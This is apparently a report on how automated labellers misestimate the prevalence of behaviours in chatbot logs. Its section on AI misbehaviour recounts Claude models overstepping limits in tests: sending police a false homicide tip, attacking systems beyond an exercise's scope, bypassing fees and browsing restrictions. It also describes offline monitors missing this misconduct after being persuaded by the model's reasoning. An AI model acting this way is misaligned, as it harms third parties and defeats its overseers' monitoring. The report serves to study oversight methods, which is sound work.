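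Prevalence varies between groups of users even when the labeller, definition and unit are fixed. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* used a single model to apply the AI Observatory's categories to three public collections. Role-play appeared in 3.0% of conversations in WildChat, 9.3% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 7.6% in ShareGPT, a set of conversations that users chose to share. Requests for advice appeared in about 29% of conversations in the first two collections and 57% in ShareGPT. Some of this variation could come from labelling errors that differ between collections, but much of it is probably real.

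### Coding on ChatGPT and Claude

A widely quoted comparison of ChatGPT and Claude combines several of these differences. Chatterji and colleagues found that computer programming accounted for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages and compared this with 33% of work-related Claude conversations. If those differences are ignored, the figures would imply that Claude's users are about eight times as likely to be coding as ChatGPT's.

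Much of that gap comes from the different denominators. About 27% of ChatGPT messages are for work, so even if every programming message were for work, programming would make up at most 16% of ChatGPT's work messages (4.2 / 27). Claude's 33% is about twice that, so the gap among work use is at least twofold. The gap may be larger when both figures are shares of all use. If Anthropic's filter removed between 35% and 48% of Claude's conversations and none of the coding, coding would make up 17–21% of all Claude conversations, four to five times ChatGPT's share. The two comparisons differ because work is a much larger part of what people do with Claude.

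The units also differ, since OpenAI counted messages and Anthropic counted conversations, but this probably does not explain the gap. Coding often involves many rounds of corrections, so coding conversations may be longer than average. If they are, coding makes up a larger share of messages than of conversations, and counting ChatGPT's conversations instead would make its coding share even smaller.

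Differences between users probably explain much of the remaining difference. A product that attracts programmers will have a high coding share no matter how carefully its provider labels conversations. Even among Claude users, the share varies by country. Anthropic reports that coding makes up over half of use in India and roughly a third worldwide.

Newer figures show the same contrast but cannot be compared directly with the earlier ones. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* notes that computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude conversations in February 2026, but this group of occupations includes more than programming. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that coding help has fallen to 4.6% of ChatGPT requests. That is still above the earlier 4.2%, which suggests that OpenAI now defines coding differently or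 counts a different set of requests. Comparing the two numbers would therefore suggest growth, even though OpenAI's own series shows a decline.

### Do longer definitions make labels more accurate?

Vague definitions cause some of this variation, so more detailed ones might reduce it. Berlin and Swanda tested this on HarmBench, a public set of prompts for checking whether models refuse harmful requests. They had one model, GPT-5.4, label 392 of these prompts under six definitions of each category, including four published by other organisations. They then compared the results with one another and with human labels.

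Any two of these sets of labels disagreed on 209 to 587 prompts per 1,000 for non-violent crime, and on 3 to 20 for hate speech. When Berlin and Swanda kept their detailed definition of non-violent crime and changed the labeller instead, three leading models were not unanimous on 84 prompts per 1,000. For this category, the choice of definition affected the labels far more than the choice among those models. Disagreement rates would be much lower in ordinary traffic, where most conversations are plainly harmless under any definition.

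The table shows how often these models, and three people who used the same detailed definitions, did not all agree on whether a prompt showed harmful intent.

| Non-unanimous labels per 1,000 prompts | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The models are much more consistent than the human reviewers only for non-violent crime, where the reviewers split on about 118 of the 392 prompts and the models on about 33. Much of that difference may come from requests involving piracy, which the written definition includes. Only one of four reviewers flagged a prompt asking how to download a copyrighted film for free, and the set contained about 100 similar cases. The other three apparently did not think of piracy as a real crime. A single reminder that it counts might have made the reviewers almost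 as consistent as the models, although Berlin and Swanda argue that reviewers cannot keep hundreds of lines of such rules in mind.

The original harassment definition shows that labels can be consistent but inaccurate. It already required a real target, hostile intent and sustained targeting, and it excluded political criticism of public figures. Measured against human labels on HarmBench, it missed 65% of harassment. Of the 26 missed cases, 17 were requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians, and 6 had generic targets, as in a request to bully a child. All four reviewers had labelled 23 of the 26 as harassment. A labeller that followed the definition faithfully would make the same mistakes every time, and any number of models could agree on those wrong labels.

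Berlin and Swanda revised particular rulings over several versions, working from other conversations on which models had disagreed, and not from the HarmBench labels:

| Harassment definition | Original version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 35% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| F1 score | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The F1 score combines precision and sensitivity into one number, with a maximum of 1. Both kinds of error fell, so the revisions improved accuracy as well as agreement. But the revised definition still missed 48% of the cases that human reviewers recognised. The published rates imply that the reviewers found harassment in about 10% of the prompts, while using the original definition would give about 5% and the revised one about 6%.

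The detail seems to have helped where it settled a question correctly and did harm where it settled one wrongly. Berlin and Swanda did not test which parts of their documents made the difference, so their results cannot show that length itself is useful. Their harassment definition also limits flags to cases where every required element is "unambiguously present". This reduces false positives, but it also lowers the measured prevalence and leaves few flags to disagree about. In at least one comparison, the detailed definition produced only 16 positive labels for harassment.

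Whether a label is accurate also depends on the standard used to judge it. On piracy, Berlin and Swanda treated the document as correct and the reviewers as mistaken. On invented claims about politicians, they treated the reviewers' labels as correct and counted the document's verdicts as missed cases. Both decisions are reasonable, but someone has to decide what the category should mean before human labels can be used as an independent test of the definition in one case and counted as errors in the other. If readers of a transparency report understand "non-violent crime" to exclude film piracy, a figure that includes it will mislead them even if every labeller has applied the definition perfectly.

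## Detecting misbehaviour by the AI system itself

Providers also label what their own models do, especially when the models work as agents, carrying out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Once a category is clearly defined, a labeller can often judge a user's request from its wording, but judging the model's conduct may also require knowing what the model was allowed to do, what information it had, and what happened outside the conversation.

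### Authorisation, knowledge and outside events

In July 2026, an automated test at Anthropic required Claude Haiku 4.5 to think up and perform example tasks on random web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted an invented witness account through the tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions but "did not rule out form submissions". A labeller that compared the model's actions with these instructions might have passed the tip, while one that considered what the testers would have wanted should have flagged it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) takes the second view and includes sensitive forms that Claude should not have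 submitted among its categories of unintended action.

An action can be acceptable in one test and a serious breach in another. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. In four other incidents, which Anthropic assessed in September 2026, the prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Visiting an outside website was therefore normal in the Institute's exercise but a warning sign in the other incidents. None of the prompts in those four incidents specified which systems the model could attack.

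Establishing what a model knew is even harder. In July, Anthropic described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning. In September it judged the same conduct misaligned, because the models had discounted strong evidence that their surroundings were real. The company wrote that it should not have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude said. Its new assessment relied partly on experiments that a labeller cannot run if it only reads transcripts. Researchers edited the evidence at some point in a transcript and ran the model again from there. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 mostly continued its attack, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

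The harm may also happen outside the transcript. The police system marked the false tip as spam, so nobody investigated it, but the model's transcript would look the same even if a detective had spent a week on it.

### An ordering agent and its automated judge

A labeller can detect some misconduct only by comparing several messages in the transcript. For example, a well-written formal letter is a good answer to the tenant's last message but perhaps a poor response to the remark two messages earlier. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, measured how often an automated judge missed problems in a chatbot that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The chatbot is in commercial use, but a test program generated the conversations, each with five to nine customer messages.

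The judge, a language model, gave each conversation a pass or fail for understanding the customer's intent, keeping to the brand's voice and personalising the service. It could also add a note about a suspected bug. A separate automatic gate decided whether the conversation counted as a failure. To create the reference labels, an analyst read every message and tool call and recorded a problem only if it recurred across conversations.

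In one batch, the automated system caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems the analyst found (22%, 95% interval 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged none, while the analyst confirmed 23 defects. The "one in five" in the title is a rough average of 18% across batches. Because this figure counts kinds of problem, one that spoiled fifty orders has the same weight as one that spoiled two, and the figure can't be used as the judge's sensitivity for individual conversations.

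The judge did worst on defects that required comparing different parts of a conversation:

| Defect | What a labeller must check | How often the judge caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented statistic, or reply in the wrong language | One reply | Sometimes |
| Wrong price | One reply and the contents of the cart | Seldom |
| Wrong account of what is in the cart | Several messages | Seldom |
| Order placed without clear confirmation, or confirmation ignored | Several messages | Very seldom |
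| "Confirm my order" applied to the wrong earlier proposal | The whole conversation | Almost never |

In one test, the customer mentioned a dairy allergy after filling the cart, then asked to confirm the order anyway. A safe reply depended on what was already in the cart, but the judge had no category for safety. Across all batches, human review found 30 recurring problems, half of them in areas the judge's form did not cover.

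The gate's more basic fault was that it never used the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote bug notes on 125, and 114 of these notes described problems with the cart or with confirming the order. The judge scored 113 of those 114 as faults of brand voice, and the gate passed all 220 conversations.

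Zhang, Wang and Lei conclude that the judge often detected the defects but the rest of the system discarded its notes. This may overstate the judge's accuracy, because they did not check its 125 notes against human labels. When two people read 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output, one found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%), with a kappa of 0.61. The judge's notes covered 57% of conversations. Unless the readers missed most defects or received unusually good conversations, many of the notes were false alarms. In that case, connecting the notes to the gate would have caught more defects but also failed many sound conversations.

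### Why a flag rate near zero says little

The gate would have reported 0% however badly the chatbot handled its orders, as long as it replied and broke none of the fixed rules. More generally, a labeller's measured prevalence should be at least the true prevalence multiplied by its sensitivity, apart from chance variation in the sample. This gives an upper limit:

true prevalence ≤ measured prevalence / sensitivity.

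*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that offline monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. The true rate is below 0.0125% if the monitor catches 80% of such cases, but could be almost 1% if it catches only 1% of them. If the monitor cannot detect the behaviour at all, the reported figure sets no upper limit on the true rate.

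A measured rate of zero can still be informative when the labeller's sensitivity is known. For example, if a labeller catches half of all defects and flags none of 100 randomly chosen conversations, the true rate is probably below 6%. Zhang, Wang and Lei are right that the gate's 0% can't be used to estimate the true rate, even with the Rogan–Gladen correction, because its sensitivity to these defects was effectively zero. Many scenarios in their test program were deliberately chosen because they depend on several messages, so the judge would probably miss a smaller share of the defects in real customers' orders.

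### Failures that users do not point out

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) estimated how many AI failures a provider would miss if it relied on users to complain instead. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade 168,563 English conversations from WildChat, after excluding jailbreak attempts, explicit material and inputs with no substantive exchange.

| Grade | Meaning | Share |
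|---|---|---|
| Good | Task accomplished without significant problems | 63% |
| Acceptable | Task accomplished with manageable problems | 21% |
| Poor or critical | Task not accomplished, or seriously flawed | 16% |

Therefore, 37% of conversations fell below "good", but more than half of those still accomplished the task. An example of an acceptable result is a 100-word summary when the user asked for 50 words.

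The same model also tagged signs of trouble, such as a user correcting the AI. It classified 18% of conversations as failing to achieve the user's goal, and in 78% of these failures the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The satisfaction classifier in OpenAI's ChatGPT study relied on the user's next message, so it would probably miss most failures where the user gives no such sign.

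The 78% is high partly because many conversations were short. In 63.5% of the sampled conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to react to the answer. In longer conversations, users left 54.7% of failures unmentioned, which better indicates how often people stay silent when they could complain. Both figures describe conversations from 2023 and 2024, mostly with GPT-4, so the failure rates do not apply to current models.

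Potts and Sudhof adjusted the labeller over three rounds against 60 conversations they had reviewed by hand. Each of them then read 100 more alongside Claude's labels and judged the labels to be of high quality. But reviewers who see a label first are more likely to agree with it, and they did not report a kappa for this check. Claude Opus 4.6 later re-examined 1,044 of the failures and rated 95% of them confirmed or plausible. That is evidence of high precision, at least as judged by another Claude model, but it did not measure how many failures the labeller missed. That number may be high, because Potts and Sudhof had tuned the labeller to leave out doubtful signs.

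### Anthropic's monitoring of its own use

Anthropic's employees use Claude agents at work, and other Claude models check samples of this activity afterwards. ai.rud.is (2026), a technical blog, summarises the coverage described in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The two offline monitors, which run on Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, check all traffic in one category but only 5% or 25% in some others.

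Sampling doesn't necessarily bias a prevalence estimate, but it makes single incidents easy to miss. If a monitor checks 5% of traffic, it has at most a 5% chance of detecting an action that occurs once, however accurate it is. According to the blog, one monitor receives only the model's output, while the other also receives the prompt. Without the prompt, a monitor may be unable to determine whether someone authorised the action.

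Monitoring coverage was weakest where the serious incidents happened. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

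Anthropic evaluated its monitors by testing whether they would have caught the three incidents it disclosed in July:

| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New live monitors that can block an action | Caught such behaviour reliably |
| Cybersecurity classifiers from Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers for autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two |
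| New offline monitors that read the model's reasoning | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident and caught the others |

Three incidents are too few to estimate a monitor's sensitivity, and a test on known incidents cannot measure false positives. Anthropic also developed some of these monitors after the incidents, so they may do worse on misconduct that nobody has anticipated.

Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives. These flags concerned faulty training environments, the simulated tasks in which its models learn. If a provider uses such decisions as reference labels, it will underestimate the precision of its monitor.

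### Delayed detection and wider searches

Claude sent the false police tip on July 18. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in its test logs 72 days later, on September 28. The company disclosed it on October 9, and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic's October account also describes models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed token or fee requirements to get data, and used link-shortening services to get around a browsing tool's limits. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier cybersecurity incidents. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such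 behaviour.

One of those earlier incidents had taken even longer to find. Before its July disclosure, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The scan left out some transcripts that should have been included, and one of them contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic discovered this in August while gathering material for an independent investigation that METR was preparing. A more accurate labeller would not have caught the incident, because the scan never covered that transcript.

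Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage selected the 9.2 million (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four again is weak evidence about what the search missed. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The result also depends on how severe an incident had to be to count. Anthropic reported the search on September 9, 19 days before it found the false tip. The search had either not covered that test, missed the tip, or classed it as less serious.

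### Does a labeller share the watched model's blind spots?

When a Claude model monitors another Claude model, the two may make the same mistakes because they were trained on similar data with similar methods. The offline monitors' failure on the Mythos 5 incident seems to support this concern. Anthropic found that the model's reasoning had led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and that the actions therefore did no real harm.

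But Anthropic's staff had also given too much weight to Claude's stated beliefs in their July assessment. The monitor's mistake may therefore come from accepting a plausible explanation, an error that a person or another company's model could also make.

A further experiment suggests that the context mattered more than the model. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual tool results from the incident without the preceding conversation. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident. A model from the same family as the watched model, or even the same model, can therefore detect signs that the watched model disregarded. However, removing context would make a labeller worse at detecting problems that depend on earlier messages, like those in the coffee orders.

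Potts and Sudhof used two other models to relabel 2,000 conversations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had labelled. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a similar distribution of failure types, but GPT-5.2 assigned fewer tags, which left many more failures without an identified cause. Potts and Sudhof think GPT-5.2 was less capable at this task, but the results could also mean that the two Claude models share a tendency to add unwarranted tags. The Claude models may also have labelled individual conversations differently, even though their overall distributions were similar.

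Evidence from other kinds of labelling is mixed too. Claude's self-assessments uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, even though the same model answered and judged the requests. In Cisco's comparison of labellers, when the definition of harassment was short, Gemini agreed with Claude far more often than GPT-5.4 did, so models from different companies can also interpret a rule in similar ways.

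A direct test would be to have models from several families label the same transcripts, with and without the watched model's reasoning, and then to check their labels against human reference labels. If family matters, models related to the watched model should miss more of its misconduct than equally capable models from other families. If persuasive reasoning is the main cause, removing the reasoning should reduce missed cases for every family.

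## What labelling errors do to a prevalence estimate

Every flagged conversation is either a true case that the labeller caught or a harmless conversation that it flagged by mistake. If P is the true prevalence, s the labeller's sensitivity and f its false positive rate, then

measured prevalence = s × P + f × (1 − P).

If the true prevalence is 10% and the labeller has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, the measured prevalence is 12.5%, made up of 8% true positives and 4.5% false positives. This calculation is exact if the two rates are the labeller's averages on the conversations being counted. Rates measured on another collection, such as WildChat, can give a wrong answer.

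When a category is rare, false positives can distort a prevalence estimate far more than missed cases can. A labeller that misses 10% of true cases lowers the estimate by 10% of the true prevalence, however rare the category is, and missed cases can never lower it by more than the true prevalence. False positives can raise it by much more than that, because they come from the harmless conversations, which vastly outnumber the true cases. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, point out that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong.

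### Ten million conversations and two labellers

Suppose a log holds 10 million conversations, of which 10,000 (0.1%) are true cases. Two labellers each catch 90% of the true cases, but one wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations and the other flags 1%.

| | Labeller A | Labeller B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 1% |
| True cases flagged | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 9,990 | 99,900 |
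| All flags | 18,990 | 108,900 |
| Measured prevalence | 0.19% | 1.09% |
| Precision | 47% | 8% |
| Correct labels | 99.89% | 98.99% |

Labellers A and B give the same label to about 99% of conversations, but B's prevalence estimate is almost six times A's, and both are too high. Overall accuracy doesn't show how good a prevalence estimate is either, since a labeller that never flagged anything would score 99.90%, higher than A or B.

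Labeller B's figure says almost nothing about the true cases. If B stopped detecting them altogether and kept making the same false positives, its measured prevalence would fall only from 1.09% to 1.00%. The same labeller could still be adequate for a common category:

| True prevalence | Measured by A | Measured by B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.09% | 9.90% |
| 1% | 1.00% | 1.89% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 1.09% |
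| 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.01% |

A's estimate is almost exactly right at a prevalence of 1% because the 10% of cases it misses happen to balance its false positives. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the two would balance only if A's false positive rate were about 0.01%, or one harmless conversation in 10,000.

A published figure also limits how high the false positive rate can have been. OpenAI reported that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If that is the uncorrected share of users its labeller flagged, the labeller must have wrongly flagged less than about 0.07% of users without such signs. But even an error rate as low as 0.035% would mean that about half the flagged users showed no such signs.

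### Comparisons between groups and months

Providers and researchers often care less about the level of a figure than about whether it is rising, or whether it is higher in one group than in another. It is tempting to assume that a labeller's errors cancel out in such comparisons. Rearranging the formula shows how far this is true:

measured prevalence = f + (s − f) × P.

If s and f are the same in two months, the measured change in prevalence between them is the true change multiplied by (s − f). For labellers A and B this factor is about 0.9, so they understate a change in percentage points by only about a tenth. They understate percentage changes much more, because the starting figure includes false positives. If the true prevalence doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, A's figure would rise by 47%, from 0.19% to 0.28%, and B's by only 8%, from 1.09% to 1.18%.

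Constant errors can hide a difference in this way, but they cannot create one or reverse its direction, as long as the labeller flags true cases more often than harmless conversations. A difference can be created or reversed when the errors vary between the groups. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) demonstrates this with simulated medical records, in which a labeller has to find mentions of an adverse reaction to a drug. The drug's true effect on such reactions is 1.0 on a logarithmic scale.

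| Simulated labeller | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions in treated patients and 1% in others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions in treated patients and 30% in others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate labeller gives an estimate closer to the true value than either of the more accurate ones, and its error is in a predictable direction. The other two are almost equally accurate, but their estimated effects differ nearly fourfold.

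Yang and Wang found similar problems when they repeated two published studies with language models as labellers. In a trial of a reading programme, human graders' scores for pupils' essays gave an effect of 0.44, while scores from eight models gave effects between 0.19 and 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the graders' scores did not give the effect closest to theirs. In a study of Russian state television, labels from some models reproduced the finding that officials tend to get credit for good economic news, while labels from others suggested that officials tend to get blamed for bad news.

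### Errors that differ by language

A labeller may score the same content differently depending on its language. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) tested Google's Perspective API, which rates how toxic a text is from 0 to 1. German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines had a median score of 0.132, while English translations of the same tweets had a median of 0.012. Translating Italian tweets into English barely changed their scores, so translation was probably not the cause. Nogara and colleagues estimate that a platform using Perspective would moderate about four times as many tweets in German as in English translation. A study that used Perspective to compare German and Italian tweets would have found the German tweets much more toxic even if they were not.

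Sensitivity also varies by language. In *SEALGuard* (2025), OpenAI's moderation model detected 59.7% of unsafe prompts in English but 29.4% in Southeast Asian languages. If it made no false positives, the same rate of misuse would look about half as high in those languages as in English. But labellers can over-flag unfamiliar text too. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a safety classifier that still flags prompts merely for being in a non-Latin script, despite training meant to prevent this.

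For a rare harm, false positives usually determine which language appears to have the higher rate. Suppose that misuse occurs in 0.1% of conversations in each of two languages. In the first language, a labeller detects 60% of misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. In the second, it detects 30% of misuse and wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless conversations. The measured prevalence is 0.16% in the first language and 0.23% in the second. Speakers of the second language appear to misuse the chatbot more, although the labeller catches half as much of their misuse.

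Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, measured how often five openly available systems missed hateful sentences and how often they flagged harmless ones, in eleven languages. The hateful sentences contained no slurs, and the harmless ones resembled hate speech, such as hate speech quoted by someone objecting to it. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard missed 9% of the hateful sentences in English, 63% in Arabic and 77% in Hindi written in Latin letters, but it flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi (20%) than in any other language. A provider that checked only false positives would conclude that the system treated Hindi speakers best. The test cases were deliberately hard, and Qwen3Guard is meant for requests to chatbots, so these percentages do not apply to ordinary traffic.

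Some apparent gaps between languages are sampling noise. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system's true error rate were 10% in each of ten languages, the best and worst results would differ by an average of 9 percentage points in a test with 100 cases per language, and by about 5 points with 400 cases per language.

### Errors that differ by the model under review

Error rates can also depend on which AI model produced the text. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a test in which a language model judged whether two smaller models had answered biology questions correctly. The judge's s − f, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect labelling, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. On mathematics questions, one model was 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the other, but the same judge's raw labels made it appear 4.6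 points less accurate.

Labelling errors can mislead a provider that wants to know whether a new chatbot misbehaves less than the old one. If the new model justifies its actions more persuasively, the monitor may miss more of its misconduct, and the measured rate would fall without any improvement in behaviour.

### When a change in the labeller looks like a trend

Labeller drift is a change in a labeller's error rates over time. If an update raised labeller A's false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.15%, its measured prevalence would go from 0.19% to 0.24%. Someone who corrected the new measurement using A's old error rates would infer that the number of true cases had risen by more than half.

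In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested the effect of such changes by having language models grade the same 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All five changes of model version shifted the average score. Updating from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 raised it by 45 points, and updating from 4.5 to 4.6 lowered it by 133. A school that made the second update between two years would have recorded a 133-point drop even if its pupils' writing had not changed. Any labeller that turns a score into a flag at a fixed threshold has the same weakness, although shifts in essay grades do not translate directly into flag rates.

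The remedy in both Sunkavalli's study and Li (2026), *Who Drifted*, is to keep a fixed set of human-labelled texts and have the current model relabel them at intervals. Because the texts never change, any change in their scores must come from the labeller. In Sunkavalli's study, relabelling 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes. The smallest change, a shift of 19 points, needed about 100 essays. Adjusting each version's scores using 100 human-graded essays reduced the false 133-point decline to almost nothing on average.

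Li ran the repeated checks alongside ordinary monitoring of a chatbot's quality to tell whether the chatbot or its judge had changed. The method recognised an unannounced change of judge model in all 60 runs. When the judge received a stricter prompt instead, the method identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs. A common alternative, which repeats a standard significance test after every new observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. If the chatbot and the judge change at about the same time, Li's method attributes the change to the judge, so a real decline in the chatbot could go unnoticed for a while.

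A fixed set of texts also cannot reveal drift caused by changes in the conversations. Suppose a labeller's false positive rate is 0.1% in English and 0.5% in another language. If that language grows from 10% to 20% of traffic, the average false positive rate rises from 0.14% to 0.18%, even though the labeller would still give every text in the fixed set the same label. For a rare harm, that alone could look like a substantial increase. Dobi and colleagues, who measure rule-breaking content at Pinterest, treat any unusual rise as suspect until they have checked the labels behind it.

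### Do online discussions become more toxic?

Researchers have reported that online discussions become more toxic as they go on, that longer discussions are more toxic, and that toxic comments attract toxic replies. Most of this evidence relied on Perspective, a toxicity classifier that Google will shut down at the end of 2026, and language models are likely to replace it. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, tested whether language models would lead to the same conclusions. They used 1.25 million news-site comments, each already rated by several people, and counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters did.

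| | Majority of raters | Claude Haiku 5.5 | One rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in toxic share per level of replies, in percentage points | −0.12 | +0.93 | −0.08 |
| Change in toxic share per doubling of thread length, in percentage points | +0.15 | +1.93 | +0.26 |
| Toxic replies to toxic comments, relative to replies to other comments | 2.39 times | 1.80 times | 1.63 times |

Toxicity falls slightly as replies get deeper according to the raters, but rises steeply according to Haiku. The main cause of the difference is the word "you". Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments without "you" or a related form such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more such words, compared with 6% and 10% for a single human rater. Deeper replies address someone more often, so Haiku's false positives rise with depth. When Yue and Vance replaced "you" with "they" in a sample of the comments, two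 thirds of Haiku's distortion disappeared. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic made the distortion worse.

In smaller samples of 10,000 to 100,000 comments, Haiku's labels and the raters' majority labels led 70–100% of the time to different conclusions about whether toxicity rose with depth, fell or did neither. Haiku's labels also reversed the order of 16 of the 74 pairs of news sites that the majority labels had clearly ranked.

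Labels from a single human rater also distorted the results, although less seriously. They led to a different conclusion about depth in 15–37% of samples but never to the opposite one. The single rater's result on whether toxicity spreads from comments to replies was further from the majority's than Haiku's was. Most of the rater's errors were unrelated to a comment's place in the discussion, so they tended to weaken real patterns rather than create false ones. However, the rater's labels exaggerated the effect of thread length.

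Checking the labellers' agreement with human raters would not have revealed the problem. Yue and Vance compared seven language-model labellers after setting each to flag as many comments as the raters did. The two with the highest kappa, both Claude models, exaggerated the trend with depth the most. Finding the error would require comparing false positive rates at different depths.

The bias also appeared on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia discussion pages, but not in a collection of chatbot conversations, where Haiku flagged harmless turns containing "you" no more often than other harmless turns. This error may therefore not affect a provider's own logs. Haiku still understated how quickly the share of unsafe turns rose in the chatbot conversations. The increase was about 1 percentage point per turn according to human labels, and about half that according to Haiku's.

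### How the choice of model and prompt changes conclusions

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested how often such errors change research findings. The name refers to p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. The researchers collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled the texts with several prompts each, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels.

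The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%, close to the 53% for random labels. With GPT-4o, one of the best, researchers would have found a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. They would have missed 32% of the differences that the human labels showed, and got the direction wrong in another 4%. Even when the conclusion was right, the size of the difference was typically off by 40% or more.

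Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. A result counts as wrong even if it barely misses statistical significance with one set of labels and barely reaches it with the other, and errors were most common near that threshold. The models are also older than those in use now, though Yue and Vance's results for Haiku 5.5 show that newer models' labels can still be misleading. On the other hand, Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed, so the remaining texts were probably easier to label than a provider's real conversations.

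Accuracy offered limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, some models with a weighted F1 score of 0.93 out of 1 still led to them half the time. Agreement between the human labellers did not predict which tasks would avoid this problem. Lengthening prompts or adding examples made little difference on average, though rewording a prompt could change the result for a particular hypothesis.

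That unpredictability makes deliberate manipulation easy. Someone choosing among the study's models and prompts could have produced a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, and hidden 98% of the real differences. In 68% of cases with a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt showed a significant difference in the opposite direction. Using only the seven best models reduced the first two figures to about 70% each.

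A provider faces the same temptation when it reports whether a safety measure has worked. It can try several reasonable labellers and publish only the result that shows the largest improvement, and an outsider who sees only the published figure cannot tell whether this happened. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers commit to their models and prompts before seeing any results, and report the findings from every combination they tried.

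## Correcting an estimate with human-checked labels

A provider that knows how often its labeller makes mistakes can remove their average effect from a prevalence figure without changing the labeller. The method rearranges the earlier formula, measured prevalence = f + (s − f) × P, where s is the labeller's sensitivity, f its false positive rate and P the true prevalence. Solving for P gives

P = (measured prevalence − f) / (s − f).

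Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Subtracting f removes the flags the labeller would produce if there were no true cases. Dividing by s − f scales up what is left, because each percentage point of true cases raises the measured figure by only s − f points.

In the example of ten million conversations, Labeller B had a measured prevalence of 1.089%, a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The correction gives (1.089% − 1%) / (0.90 − 0.01), or 0.1%, which is the true prevalence. But because the calculation subtracts two nearly equal numbers, a small error in the false positive rate would cause a large relative error in the corrected estimate.

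### The margin of error

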